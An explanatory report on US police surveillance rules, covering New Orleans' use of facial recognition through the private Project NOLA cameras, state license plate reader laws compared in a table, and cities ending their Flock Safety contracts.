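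By July 2022, killings in New Orleans had reached numbers last seen in the years after Hurricane Katrina. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that the city council voted 4–2 to let police use facial recognition for 39 listed crimes.

Two weeks later the council added safeguards. It had planned to require a judge's approval for each police search, but the judges objected that nobody had explained the technology to them, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). The final version instead required quarterly reports to the council and banned searches in investigations of abortion or consensual sex between adults.

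For each search, police had to send a still image to a state center, where at least two trained examiners had to agree on a match. Investigators complained that the process was slow and often produced nothing. City records showed that these searches helped lead to an arrest in only one case between October 2022 and spring 2025.

Meanwhile, officers had found a faster way to identify people through Project NOLA, a nonprofit with about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches. After an $87,000 bequest from a local woman, its founder, former police officer Bryan Lagarde, bought cameras that could recognize faces from about 700 feet away. He said he had a database of more than 30,000 suspected and known criminals. When the cameras recognized someone on the watch list, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones.

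The Washington Post revealed the alerts in May 2025. Project NOLA claimed its face cameras had helped with at least 34 arrests since early 2023. The Post could not verify that total, but it found that the cameras had played a role in dozens of arrests, including those of at least four people charged only with nonviolent crimes. Police had left all of these arrests out of their facial recognition reports to the council. Without a full list of cases, outsiders cannot work out how often the software was wrong.

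The district attorney, Jason Williams, compared Lagarde to a neighbor who looks out her window and calls the police. The comparison fits unsolicited tips, but not a 2024 case in which a detective investigating a stolen cellphone gave Lagarde pictures of the thief. Project NOLA searched for the man's clothes, found a better image of his face and supplied a possible name. Once police had a warrant, Lagarde added the man to his watch list, and the cameras detected him a few days later. The police report did not mention facial recognition. A police sergeant said the detective had asked only for video, not for the man's location.

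Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick had paused the alerts in April 2025, after the Post began requesting records but before the story appeared. She wanted the city to run its own live system. Two council members proposed an ordinance that would have allowed police and partners such as Project NOLA to use live facial recognition, with new reporting rules.

A co-author of New Orleans' proposal to expand facial recognition withdrew it in August. His mayoral campaign said the proposal needed more study, including a review of a new state law on immigration enforcement, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The ACLU of Louisiana argued that no city ordinance could stop the state or federal government from taking over a system the city had built.

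That September, Project NOLA cut off officers' remote access to its cameras because homicide footage had reached a television production company. It restored access after a meeting in November but left the live facial recognition alerts off, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*. The 2022 rules still applied.

The pause stopped the app, but Lagarde says in NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) that he still sends city police "unsolicited" information when his cameras spot someone police want. He also runs searches for state and federal agencies. About 200 cameras were checking passersby against hot lists of roughly 250 people, including some Lagarde had chosen to track himself. He reported hundreds of hits on busy days. With so few people on the lists, many of those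 hits must be repeat sightings or false matches, but no published figures show how many there are of each.

In April 2026 the ACLU still accused police of using a private organization to avoid democratic control, and pointed out that the council had refused to pass a law endorsing the arrangement. Lagarde says the people who host his cameras provide the oversight because they can unplug them, but people walking past on Bourbon Street don't have that option.

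### Asking someone else to search

Other cities' bans have a similar weakness. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) examined 17 of them. Officials in six of those cities said police could still access facial recognition through loopholes, such as clauses that let them use systems run by state or federal agencies or private companies.

Some officers in Austin and San Francisco have gotten around their cities' bans by quietly asking police in nearby towns to run searches for them, the Post found in 2024. Austin officers had received at least 13 sets of results from a neighboring department since Austin's 2020 ban. San Francisco police had made at least five requests, none of which produced a match. These numbers are small for several years, so the bans may well have prevented many searches. But the counts include only requests that left a record, and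 officers can also ask by phone.

San Francisco's ban covers facial recognition on "City-issued" software and devices, and information obtained from it. Read literally, that could leave out a search on another department's computer. But the city also says officers may receive an outside match only if nobody requested it, which would make little sense if they were free to ask for one.

Federal agencies could soon raise more questions about what local bans cover. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) describes a Department of Homeland Security document with plans to issue local police the facial recognition technology that immigration agents use. San Francisco's ban seems to bar an officer from running such an app on a city phone, but it is less clear whether it covers the same app on a phone supplied by the federal government.

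## What do states require of license plate readers?

State laws on license plate readers vary widely. New Hampshire police generally have to erase a scan within three minutes, Alabama's rules allow five years, and Texas has no statute on the subject. The strictest laws passed in 2025 and 2026 let police keep scans for 21 days and list what officers may search for. Since most courts still let police search these records without a warrant, a state statute is often the main legal limit on police.

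### How many states have a law?

At least 28 states had a statute on license plate readers, according to a September 28, 2026, table from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which tracks state laws. *License Plate Reader Laws by State (2026)*, a 2026 guide by the privacy website State of Surveillance, describes the table.

Some sources still give lower counts of states with license plate reader laws. In August 2025, the trucking magazine Land Line repeated NCSL's earlier figure of 16, which the State of Oregon dates to February 2022. A month later, *Automatic License Plate Recognition Systems* (2025), a survey by the policy research association LAPPA, counted 23.

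LAPPA's count is 23 states, five fewer than NCSL's 28. LAPPA included regulations and some very narrow laws, which added New York, Oklahoma and Rhode Island. Without those three, its total is 20. NCSL's count leaves them out but includes six states that passed laws later, in 2026 (Connecticut, Kentucky, New Jersey, New Mexico, Oregon and Washington), and two that LAPPA left out, Indiana and Iowa.

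Some of the 28 states do not regulate police use in any detail. Kansas only exempts plate data from open-records requests, and Indiana's law covers only homeowners' associations. Colorado has a general rule that agencies must destroy government camera footage after three years.

Some new laws also expand the use of cameras, including one that Carscoops' *North Carolina Legalizes AI Plate Cameras On Nearly Every State Road* (2026) reported on in August. Arkansas amended its law in 2025 to let private landowners and businesses use plate readers if they delete the data after 60 days, according to Virginia Mercury's *Virginia is 1 of just 3 states that passed license plate reader* (2025). At least 16 states considered plate reader bills that year, but only Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia enacted one.

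### Four laws compared

Washington, Connecticut and Virginia set similar retention periods but differ on data sharing and on what happens after a violation. California's law is older and leaves much more for each agency to decide. *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws* (Chen, 2026) explains Connecticut's rules to the state's legislators.

| | Washington (2026) | Connecticut (2026) | Virginia (2025) | California (2015) |
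|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police uses | Stolen cars, missing people, more serious crimes and warrants | Hot lists, missing people, warrants, active criminal cases | Criminal cases, missing people, hot-list alerts | Set by the agency's own policy |
| Retention period | 21 days | 21 days | 21 days | Set by the agency; 60 days for the Highway Patrol |
| Sharing | Washington agencies, or as a court case requires | Connecticut agencies; police in three nearby states if they sign a promise; others usually need a warrant | Virginia police; outsiders need a legal order | Other California public agencies |
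| Public access | Scans exempt; search logs partly redacted | Scans exempt; redacted logs and most camera locations public | Scans exempt | Usage policy must be public |
| Audits | Internal, every year | Usage reports; audit results public | Internal | No state audit |
| Remedies | Lawsuits, criminal charges, some evidence excluded | Lawsuits, officer discipline | Criminal charges | Lawsuits, with minimum damages |

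Connecticut's limits took effect on October 1, 2026. The state's agencies can join a multistate or national sharing network only if the network requires every participant to declare in writing that it will follow Connecticut's rules. If police suspect that an outside agency has broken those rules, they must tell the state's police standards council, which can order every department in Connecticut to stop sharing with that agency.

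These promises still depend on outsiders telling the truth. The original act would also have stopped vendors from storing one agency's data with another's, but the legislature removed that provision later that year.

### Washington's SB 6002

Washington had no plate-reader law until Governor Bob Ferguson signed SB 6002 on March 30, 2026. The bill passed the House 84–10 and the Senate 39–10, after researchers found that the Border Patrol had been searching local cameras.

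The law allows state and local agencies to use plate readers only for the purposes it lists. Police can compare scans with certain state and federal databases, such as lists of missing people. They can also enter or search for a plate or a vehicle description if an officer decides it is "relevant and material" to an investigation. The vehicle must also be stolen, linked to a missing or endangered person, connected to a felony or gross misdemeanor, or registered to someone wanted on a warrant for one. Other agencies can use readers for parking enforcement, traffic studies and checks on commercial trucks.

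This rules out searches over ordinary traffic infractions, which were common in the Texas state police log. But an officer, not a judge, decides whether a search is relevant.

SB 6002 separately bans using plate readers for immigration enforcement, for investigating reproductive or gender-affirming care that is legal in Washington, or for monitoring protests and other constitutionally protected activity. The ban is awkwardly worded. In *What to Know About the New Restrictions on Flock and Similar Camera*, MRSC, a nonprofit that advises local governments in the state, interprets it as applying to state agencies. Local police would still have trouble justifying an immigration search, because civil immigration enforcement isn't among the permitted purposes and an older state law already bars them from it.

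Agencies also can't collect plate data at schools, places of worship, courts, food banks, or facilities that handle immigration matters or provide protected health care. For health care, the ban also covers the "immediate surroundings" and access routes. For the other places, it seems to cover only the building and adjacent parking lots. A camera on the street outside the Subaru driver's church might therefore be legal, and the community hall isn't on the list.

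Before stopping a car because of an alert, an officer must immediately check the plate by eye and confirm by other means that the number is in a permitted database, unless the officer has an independent reason for the stop. The rule should catch misread plates like the one in Toledo, but not outdated alerts like the one that led police to stop Amber Newell.

### Private data, vendors and outside agencies

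Washington police need a warrant based on probable cause to obtain plate data from private owners. The rule goes well beyond what courts have required under the Fourth Amendment. It covers records from homeowners' associations, shops and repossession companies, and as written, it has no exception for owners who volunteer them. Police can still accept an ordinary doorbell clip from a neighbor, as long as the camera doesn't also read plates.

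Vendors must set sharing to "off" by default, and they can't use a software update to change an agency's sharing permissions without the agency's knowledge or explicit consent. These rules should prevent some of the confusion of 2025, when police chiefs said they didn't know the Border Patrol could search their cameras.

The rules on sharing between police departments are less clear. One provision forbids an agency to disclose data except as a judicial proceeding requires, while the next lets other authorized state and local agencies access the system directly. MRSC warns that if "judicial proceeding" means a case already filed in court, a city's police might not be able to give data to a neighboring department or to prosecutors deciding whether to bring charges. Under a literal reading, a detective from the next town could log in and see a record, but the first town's detective could not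 email it to them. Several agencies suspended their cameras while they worked out what the law meant.

### Registration and liability

In Washington, each agency must register its license plate reader system with the state attorney general, and the agency's head must certify that the system complies with the law. The legislature gave agencies 180 days to do this, until late September 2026, but the attorney general's office says there is no fixed deadline, though an agency can't operate an unregistered system. A late agency could probably register and switch its cameras back on.

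By August 31, the office had listed 58 agencies, all police departments or sheriff's offices. They include the Yakima County Sheriff's Office, where someone had run two searches for ICE the year before. The attorney general hasn't verified the certifications, so the list shows which agencies use the cameras but not whether they obey the law. Agencies have until December 1, 2027, to adopt a usage policy and submit their first annual report, which must include alerts, stops, arrests, prosecutions and camera locations.

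Someone who willfully misuses a system commits a gross misdemeanor, punishable by up to 364 days in jail. A person injured by a violation can sue for damages or a court order and may recover attorney's fees. Vendors under contract with agencies also face claims under the state's consumer-protection law.

Courts must generally exclude evidence that police obtained by knowingly violating the section on permitted uses. The warrant rule for private data is in a different section, so courts might not have to exclude evidence that police obtained without the required warrant.

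Other states differ on whom people can sue. In Connecticut, people can get a court order, but not damages, against an agency. The attorney general can seek damages from a vendor and a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Oregon's SB 1516, signed one day after Washington's law, lets people sue companies that sell or misuse plate data, according to *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers* (Nanguneri, 2026).

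Senator Yasmin Trudeau, who sponsored Washington's SB 6002, called it "the strongest bill in the country". That may be fair for private data, but New Hampshire's retention period is far shorter. *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (Goldstein-Street, 2026) reports that the ACLU's Washington chapter led the campaign for the law but ended up disappointed. The original bill would have required scans to be deleted after 72 hours and limited their use in criminal investigations to felonies.

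### Should the public be able to see the scans?

In November 2025 a judge in Skagit County, Washington, ruled that pictures from the Flock cameras in Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley were public records, even though Flock stored them. The ruling suggested that anyone could request photographs of a particular car, with the times and places. Local officials worried that stalkers would make such requests, and some cities cut back their use of the cameras.

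SB 6002 now exempts plate data from public disclosure, except for genuine research that doesn't identify individuals. Maryland has had a similar exemption since 2014, according to EFF's table of state laws.

EFF's *Open Records Laws Reveal ALPRs’ Sprawling Surveillance* (2026) objects that reporters and campaigners have used records requests to expose abuse and false claims about the cameras. The objection is strong for audit logs, because most of what the public knows about immigration searches, protest searches and the Texas abortion case comes from these records of what officers did. But an independent check on misread plates requires the photographs themselves.

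Plate scans and search logs need different rules because scans reveal where drivers went, while logs mainly reveal how police behaved. Washington and Connecticut both make this distinction. Connecticut keeps scans confidential but lets people request search logs, audit results and camera locations, except for any location that a federal grant required to be kept secret.

Washington requires agencies to black out part of any plate number in a log they release, but this redaction can make misuse harder to detect. Marci Bakely found her ex-boyfriend's searches for her car in published logs, which would have been harder with partial plate numbers.

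Connecticut partly solves this by letting owners request scans of their own cars. If a car has several owners or regular users, all of them must join the request, so someone can't use the law to track a spouse who drives the family car.

### What a retention limit changes

Suppose one camera records 10,000 vehicles a day. Once the system has been running for longer than its retention period, it deletes as many records each day as it adds, so the number it holds is

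vehicles per day × days of retention

| Retention period | Example | Records held |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | New Hampshire | About 21 |
| 2 days | Illustration only | 20,000 |
| 7 days | Flock's recommended setting since August 2026 | 70,000 |
| 21 days | Washington, Connecticut and Virginia | 210,000 |
| 30 days | Flock's earlier default | 300,000 |
| 5 years | Alabama | 18,250,000 |

The traffic figure is invented, and the New Hampshire number assumes steady traffic all day. These are also counts of records rather than of different cars, since one commuter might account for 40 records in a month.

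New Hampshire's law effectively allows hot-list alerts but not searches of past scans. Police must delete a scan within three minutes unless it led to an arrest, a citation or protective custody, or identified a car from a missing- or wanted-person broadcast. Police could not have carried out the Brown University search there, because they had no plate number until they looked through stored pictures.

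Cutting retention from 30 days to 21 removes 30% of the stored records, far less than the 90% that Washington's original 72-hour proposal would have removed. Three weeks is still long enough to show where someone lives, works and worships.

Police in California argue that old records have helped solve cold cases and find missing people. This is plausible, since some victims report crimes late and detectives may take months to identify a suspect's car. But most deletion laws let police save records they already need for a case, and all 18 jurisdictions where LAPPA found retention limits had some way to keep data longer. Deletion deadlines mainly hurt investigations where police learn that a car matters only after its records are gone.

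The examples that California police groups cite can't show how often this would happen. Flock's figures suggest that most searches without a full plate wouldn't need older records, but the rest could well include cold cases.

Old records can also help the accused. The police chief in Tustin, California, said plate readers had helped clear an innocent man, according to CalMatters' *‘Don’t Flock me’*. If a driver in Washington is arrested a month after a crime, police might already have deleted the scan showing the car was across town. Minnesota, Nebraska and Utah let criminal defendants ask an agency to preserve data, but in most states with retention limits only government agencies can do so. Defendants in those three states still have to ask before the deletion deadline, so the right is of little use to someone arrested after it.

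### Illinois and California: rules without much enforcement

Illinois restricts why plate data can be shared but doesn't limit how long it can be kept. Since January 2024, state law has barred sharing the data to investigate people over their immigration status or over abortion care that is legal in Illinois. Police from other states must promise in writing not to use the data for either purpose.

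In August 2025 the Illinois secretary of state said an audit had found that Flock gave Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data in violation of the law. The promise had not prevented federal access through the vendor, but the audit uncovered it, which supports having someone outside the police check for violations.

California's SB 34, in force since 2016, requires agencies to publish a policy and hear public comment before starting a plate-reader program. It bars them from sharing data with federal or out-of-state agencies. A person who discovers that a violation has harmed them can sue for at least $2,500.

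Police departments have repeatedly broken the sharing rule. A state audit found violations in 2020, and reporters were still finding them in 2026. Since June 2024, the attorney general has contacted 18 agencies about known or possible violations and sued one city, El Cajon, according to CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026). More than 230 California police and sheriff's departments use plate readers, but a violation rate can't be calculated from these figures because the 18 are only the agencies that came to the attorney general's attention.

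California lawmakers have tried and failed to update the rules every year since 2022. In 2025 they passed SB 274, which would have required the state justice department to audit agencies annually, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The bill would also have made police delete most data after 60 days. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, saying the rules would impede criminal investigations, CalMatters' *Newsom just vetoed a bill to regulate license plate readers* (2025) reports.

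The 2026 bill, SB 1013, began with a 30-day deletion rule, but its final version only required police to "archive" data after 60 days. Police could then search the archive with a warrant, or without one for an active investigation or a search for a vehicle. A camera that scans 10,000 vehicles a day would still add 3.65 million records to the archive every year. The bill would also have limited searches to criminal suspects and missing people, turned off sharing with national databases by default, and required the attorney general to audit agencies at random.

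The archive rule was a reasonable compromise for old cases, because it kept the records but made casual searches harder. But the exception for active investigations could have let officers avoid much of the rule, since they can describe almost any search as part of one. Nearly 40 police agencies and unions still opposed the bill. Cory Salzillo of the California State Sheriffs' Association said it would have made plate data less useful for solving crimes and clearing innocent people.

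SB 1013 passed the Senate but failed on August 31, the last day of the session, because majority leader Cecilia Aguiar-Curry stopped it before the Assembly could vote. Senator Sabrina Cervantes, who wrote the bill, said she would keep pursuing the issue in 2027.

### Private cameras

Most state laws barely address private plate readers. In September 2025, the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association found only four states whose rules covered both government and private users: Arkansas, California, Illinois and Tennessee. Minnesota's rules covered private systems when police used their data. Maine was the only state that didn't permit private individuals to use plate readers.

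A law that limits only police cameras gives police a reason to use private ones instead. Washington's warrant rule addresses this for police but doesn't stop a homeowners' association from keeping its own scans for years. Arkansas is stricter with private owners, who can keep scans for 60 days, than with police, who can keep them for 150.

New York had no plate-reader statute when NCSL updated its table in September 2026. A bill from October concerns privately operated readers, which a law limited to the police would not cover.

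### Governors and Congress

Governors can act without the legislature, mainly through their control of money and state roads. In 2026, the Texas governor paused the use of the state's car insurance fee to pay for Flock cameras. The pause makes new cameras harder to afford, but it doesn't remove existing ones or limit who can search their data. The Texas state police have kept their own network.

Florida has ordered the removal of plate readers from state highways, though an order limited to those highways leaves cameras on city streets in place. States decide who may install equipment beside their highways. The State of Oregon's review found that 13 state transportation departments had policies on plate readers there. The most common requirement was that the applicant be a police agency. Missouri has no plate-reader statute, but its governor has issued Executive Order 26-18. A later governor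 can usually reverse an executive order more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

As of September 3, 2026, Congress had passed no law specifically governing police use of plate readers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate* (2026). One pending House bill, H.R. 9800, would ban federal agencies from using them and stop states and cities from buying them with federal money. Another, H.R. 9716, would require federal agents to get a warrant before searching state and local systems.

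## Why are cities ending their camera contracts, and what changes when they do?

Even in a state with no law on license plate readers, a city can regulate them through its contract with the vendor. It can ask for a shorter retention period or narrower data sharing, and if it can't get terms it trusts, it can end the contract. Local governments began doing so in large numbers in the summer of 2026. Ending a contract stops the city's own cameras, but neighboring police, private owners and other vendors can still record the same drivers.

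### How many have left

The most recent count, from the Institute for Justice (2026), lists 284 local governments that canceled or declined to renew a plate-reader contract between January 2025 and October 22, 2026. It leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched vendors.

Other totals seem to contradict each other. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that the Oakland group Secure Justice had counted 214 cities and counties that dropped Flock between 2021 and late August 2026. Of these, 165 left in 2026, including 90 in August. But in mid-August Stateline cited a count by the campaign group DeFlock of just over 50 cancellations, suspensions, rejections and deactivations since January. The Washington Examiner's *Flock sees controversial camera contracts canceled in 23 states* (2026) gave a figure of about 23.

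Timing explains much of the gap. Without the 90 from August, Secure Justice's total for 2026 would be 75, much closer to DeFlock's. The Examiner also counted only city council votes, which leaves out decisions by mayors, sheriffs and police chiefs. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes counties, sheriffs and institutions, and it counts suspensions as well as terminations. DeFlock's definition was about as broad, so its list was probably less complete.

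None of these lists is exact. The Institute for Justice seems to count Newburgh, New York, twice, in September and again in October. Its total is already out of date, since San Diego's council voted in November to end its program, and Matos (2026), in *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety*, reports a 5–2 vote in Columbia, Missouri, the same month.

Flock says it has signed about ten new cities in 2026 for every one that did not renew. If Secure Justice's 165 departures were all nonrenewals, Flock would have signed about 1,650 cities in eight months, more than a quarter of its municipal customers. The company hasn't released how many it has signed. It may be leaving out cities that quit before their contracts ended, which would make the ratio look better. Still, 284 departures would be less than 5% of Flock's roughly 6,000 municipal contracts, so most of its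 customers have stayed.

### Why they left

Most of the recent entries in the Institute for Justice's list mention residents' privacy concerns or a loss of trust. Hutto, Texas, objected that partner agencies could search its data without having to follow its rules. Other places had more practical reasons. Hewitt, Texas, lost the state money for its cameras, and Itasca County, Minnesota, called its cameras "easy money to cut". Panama City, Florida, canceled after the state ordered plate readers off its roadsides.

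Vandalism was also a factor in a few places. Stateline reports that the sheriff's office in Burnet County, Texas, removed all its fixed Flock cameras in August after repeated damage. The office had opened criminal cases but had no suspects.

The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, said the cameras had become "less useful" because other local governments had stopped using them. Much of what a city buys from Flock is access to its neighbors' cameras, so each cancellation could make the next one easier. Richmond's contract runs until July 2027.

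### Four decisions compared

| City | What prompted the decision | Decision | What happened to the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus, Ohio | Alleged misuse by officers | No renewal; the council won't hold a vote | Covered in September |
| Albany, California | Fear of immigration enforcement, distrust of vendors | Council rejected a Motorola contract, with four against and one abstaining | Flock's contract expired September 11 |
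| Plymouth, Minnesota | A wrongful stop | Council voted to cancel on September 22 | Police unplugged them |
| Cleveland, Ohio | An expiring contract that police wanted to keep | Six-month extension in July, with six council members opposed | Kept, with promised guardrails |

Columbus limited data sharing before it gave up on the cameras. A police audit had found that more than 15,000 of almost 20 million searches were related to immigration, and that a Columbus officer had run only one of those. In July the department stopped sharing data across the state and the country and began choosing individual local agencies to share with, according to Matter News' *Local Politics*. At a council hearing in August, police said Flock had helped solve 54% of the year's homicides, a figure that doesn't show how many they would have solved without it. Of the 55 residents who signed up to speak, five supported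 keeping the cameras.

A USA Today database then showed that one of the city's own officers had searched for a single vehicle more than 200 times, a problem that limits on outside agencies could not fix. The police chief said the searches did not appear to be part of an investigation, and the department's audit had not flagged them. WYSU's *Ginther suspends Columbus' use of Flock license plate cameras* (2026) reports that Mayor Andrew Ginther, who had defended the cameras, suspended all 65 on September 3. A second officer came under investigation later that month.

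On December 2 the council president, Shannon Hardin, said a majority of members would not support renewal, and Ginther announced that the city would let the contract lapse. It expires on December 25 (Shillcock, 2026, *Columbus will not renew Flock camera contract after reported misuse by police*). Hardin is running against Ginther for mayor in 2027, so neither had much reason to defend an unpopular program. Ginther is still open to plate readers, but he told reporters that the city first needed an independent audit, better safeguards and "the right partner" (Focal News, 2026, *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract*).

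Albany's council rejected a Motorola contract that would have replaced Flock and cut the number of cameras from 34 to 24. The city had looked for a vendor with a record of transparency and a public dashboard, and received six proposals. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) quotes Councilman John Miki, who wanted police to have good tools but voted no. He said residents trusted the department but not the companies, and did not believe that others could be kept from misusing the data. Better contract terms would probably not have satisfied them.

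In Cleveland, by contrast, officers told reporters that every investigation now starts with a Flock search, according to WYSU's *Ohio cities take different approaches to Flock camera privacy concerns* (2026). The administration could have sought a one-year extension through the city's Board of Control, but the City of Cleveland (2026) said in a May letter that it would ask the council instead. The council approved six months. *Cleveland extends Flock contract 6 months, promises guardrails* (Richmond, 2026) reports evidence that immigration authorities had accessed the city's cameras without its knowledge. Cleveland is also looking for another vendor, so the extension may have postponed the decision more than settled it.

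Oxford, a college town in the same state, rejected a similar compromise. A police review commission had recommended sharing Oxford's data only with departments in the surrounding counties, instead of with 2,215 departments. But a council member said in WYSU's *Oxford terminates Flock contract while other Butler County residents protest* (2026) that residents still didn't want to rely on other departments.

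### The clauses that matter

In July the Los Angeles police said they would not renew their contract with Flock because they objected to its data terms. The department's chief information officer wanted clear terms on who owns the data and on "what happens with the data once they collect it". A city could settle the second point by listing the permitted uses and requiring them to end when the contract ends. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) reported that the two sides were still negotiating in September.

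*Sharing defaults.* The ACLU's *Resolution to end municipality's relationship with Flock* (2026), a model for cities that want to leave, objects that Flock promotes nationwide sharing. A contract can turn sharing off by default and require the city to approve each agency, but any approved agency could still leak data. After Columbus shortened its list of agencies with access, the Licking County sheriff's office could still search the city's cameras. At the August hearing, a campaigner described a deputy from that office stopping a mother for speeding and holding her for ICE. The campaigner did not show that the deputy had used Flock, but her example explains why the shorter list did not reassure the audience.

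Columbus police adopted a policy that limits plate records to seven days and footage from neighborhood safety cameras to 14, with exceptions for evidence. According to the Columbus Navigator, it took effect on September 30, when the plate readers were already covered with bags. A contract could set the same limits, and it should also specify what happens to the data when the contract ends. J News Network's *Columbus will not renew its Flock license plate reader contract, mayor says* (2026) notes that Ginther's December statement did not mention the data already collected. If the system kept deleting on schedule, most ordinary scans would have been deleted by early October. South Windsor, Connecticut, avoided that uncertainty by voting to purge its data when it removed its cameras.

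Flock owns the cameras, so a city can't simply take them down and throw them away. The morning after the council's vote, Plymouth's police suspended their officers' accounts and sent Flock a formal cancellation letter. The police chief told Feder (2026, *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*) that he had heard nothing back apart from some contact with a local representative. After more than a week, he had his staff disconnect the power cords. The cameras were still on their poles on October 23. Feder is the driver Plymouth police wrongly stopped, so he isn't a neutral reporter, but he quotes the chief directly and checked two of the cameras himself.

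Eugene, Oregon's contract required Flock to remove its equipment at a "commercially reasonable time" agreed by both sides, which gave the city no date to enforce, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2025). Dayton, Ohio, and Evanston, Illinois, covered their cameras with trash bags while they waited for removal, 404 Media reports. Residents can see for themselves that a bagged camera is blocked. In Eugene, Flock turned a camera back on after police had ordered it shut down, and the department found out from a member of the community, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026). A stronger clause would require the vendor to switch off all its equipment immediately, confirm the shutdown in writing and remove the hardware within a fixed number of days.

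Eugene could end its contract with Flock immediately for any reason it considered to be in the public interest, and owed only for finished work. Midland, Texas, had to give 60 days' notice. Abington, Pennsylvania, had two contracts. One ended in August 2026, and it will let the other run until February 2028 at $10,500 a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Several councils have instead cut funding for the cameras from next year's budget.

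A contract can also lapse without a public vote. Bloomington, Indiana's contract expired on March 5, 2026, and the mayor announced on April 15 that the city would not renew it (City of Bloomington, 2026). Automatic renewal can likewise let a vendor keep its contract without a vote, so a city that wants regular control should require a vote for each renewal.

### What Flock changed in August

Flock announced new safeguards on August 13, 2026, and the ACLU published objections the same day.

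| Change | The ACLU's objection |
|---|---|
| Recommended retention falls from 30 days to seven | Possibly a step in the right direction, but 48 hours would be better, and agencies can still choose longer |
| Evidence Mode keeps records longer for a case | It could preserve data on many people whom police don't suspect |
| Offense filtering lets a city refuse outside searches for chosen offenses | Officers got around an earlier filter and can pick a false reason from a menu |
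| Every search needs a case code, except in emergencies | Flock has had an optional version since July 2025 and hasn't shown how making it mandatory stops abuse |
| All police customers must use the audit tool, which can lock out suspicious users | No independent evaluator has measured how much misuse it catches |

Evidence Mode could matter more than the shorter retention period. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, describe it as a way to keep data that is evidence in a case. But in the statement the ACLU quotes, Flock says the mode preserves data "when a search is tied to a case number". If it works that way, the new case-code rule could cause the system to save the results of almost every search, including sightings of innocent drivers. A city could prevent this by requiring in the contract that only records a detective selects be kept.

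It is also hard to tell how much police would lose under a seven-day limit, because Flock applied its 90% figure to all searches in its statement, while its chief executive, Garrett Langley, applied it only to searches without a full license plate number.

The ACLU's objection to case codes seems weaker than its objection to offense filtering, because a supervisor can at least check a case number against a file.

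Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice called the changes "window dressing" because police would still decide whom to search, a decision he thinks judges should make. No software setting would meet that objection. Chuck Wexler, who runs a police research group, thought a balance between privacy and policing was possible but more likely to come from department policy than from company changes. Columbus tried department policy but still decided to leave Flock.

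### What stays after a city leaves

Some cities replace Flock with a competitor. Axios' *Denver cuts ties with Flock* (2026) reports that Denver chose Axon, which already supplied its police with body cameras. The city said the new contract would bar sharing its data with federal authorities. Colorado Politics reports that the plate records will be stored on the same Axon platform as body-camera footage. Mayor Mike Johnston compared the platform's security with the protection of medical information. That security may help keep out hackers, but it would not stop an authorized officer from looking up a former romantic partner.

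Other cities have tried to prevent new cameras from replacing the old ones. Englewood, Colorado, canceled its Flock contract and rejected Axon cameras at the same time. El Paso, Texas, shut down 150 cameras and barred city officials from installing more without the council's approval. That approval requirement is a small version of a surveillance ordinance and, unlike a cancellation, applies to every vendor.

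A city's decision doesn't bind its neighbors. The city of Newburgh has dropped Flock, but the surrounding Town of Newburgh still uses it, so a city resident can be recorded a few minutes from home. Flock's separate contracts with homeowners' associations and shops also continue. Other agencies keep any records they exported before the cancellation, even if the city deletes its own copies.

Canceling a contract reduces what a city's own police can see. When a council member asked what would happen if Columbus let its contract lapse, Deputy Chief Tim Myers answered, "Our ability to access Flock would go away." Police would lose access to neighboring departments' cameras as well as the city's own. But an officer could presumably still ask a nearby department to run a search, as Austin officers did with facial recognition, unless the city also adopts a rule against it.
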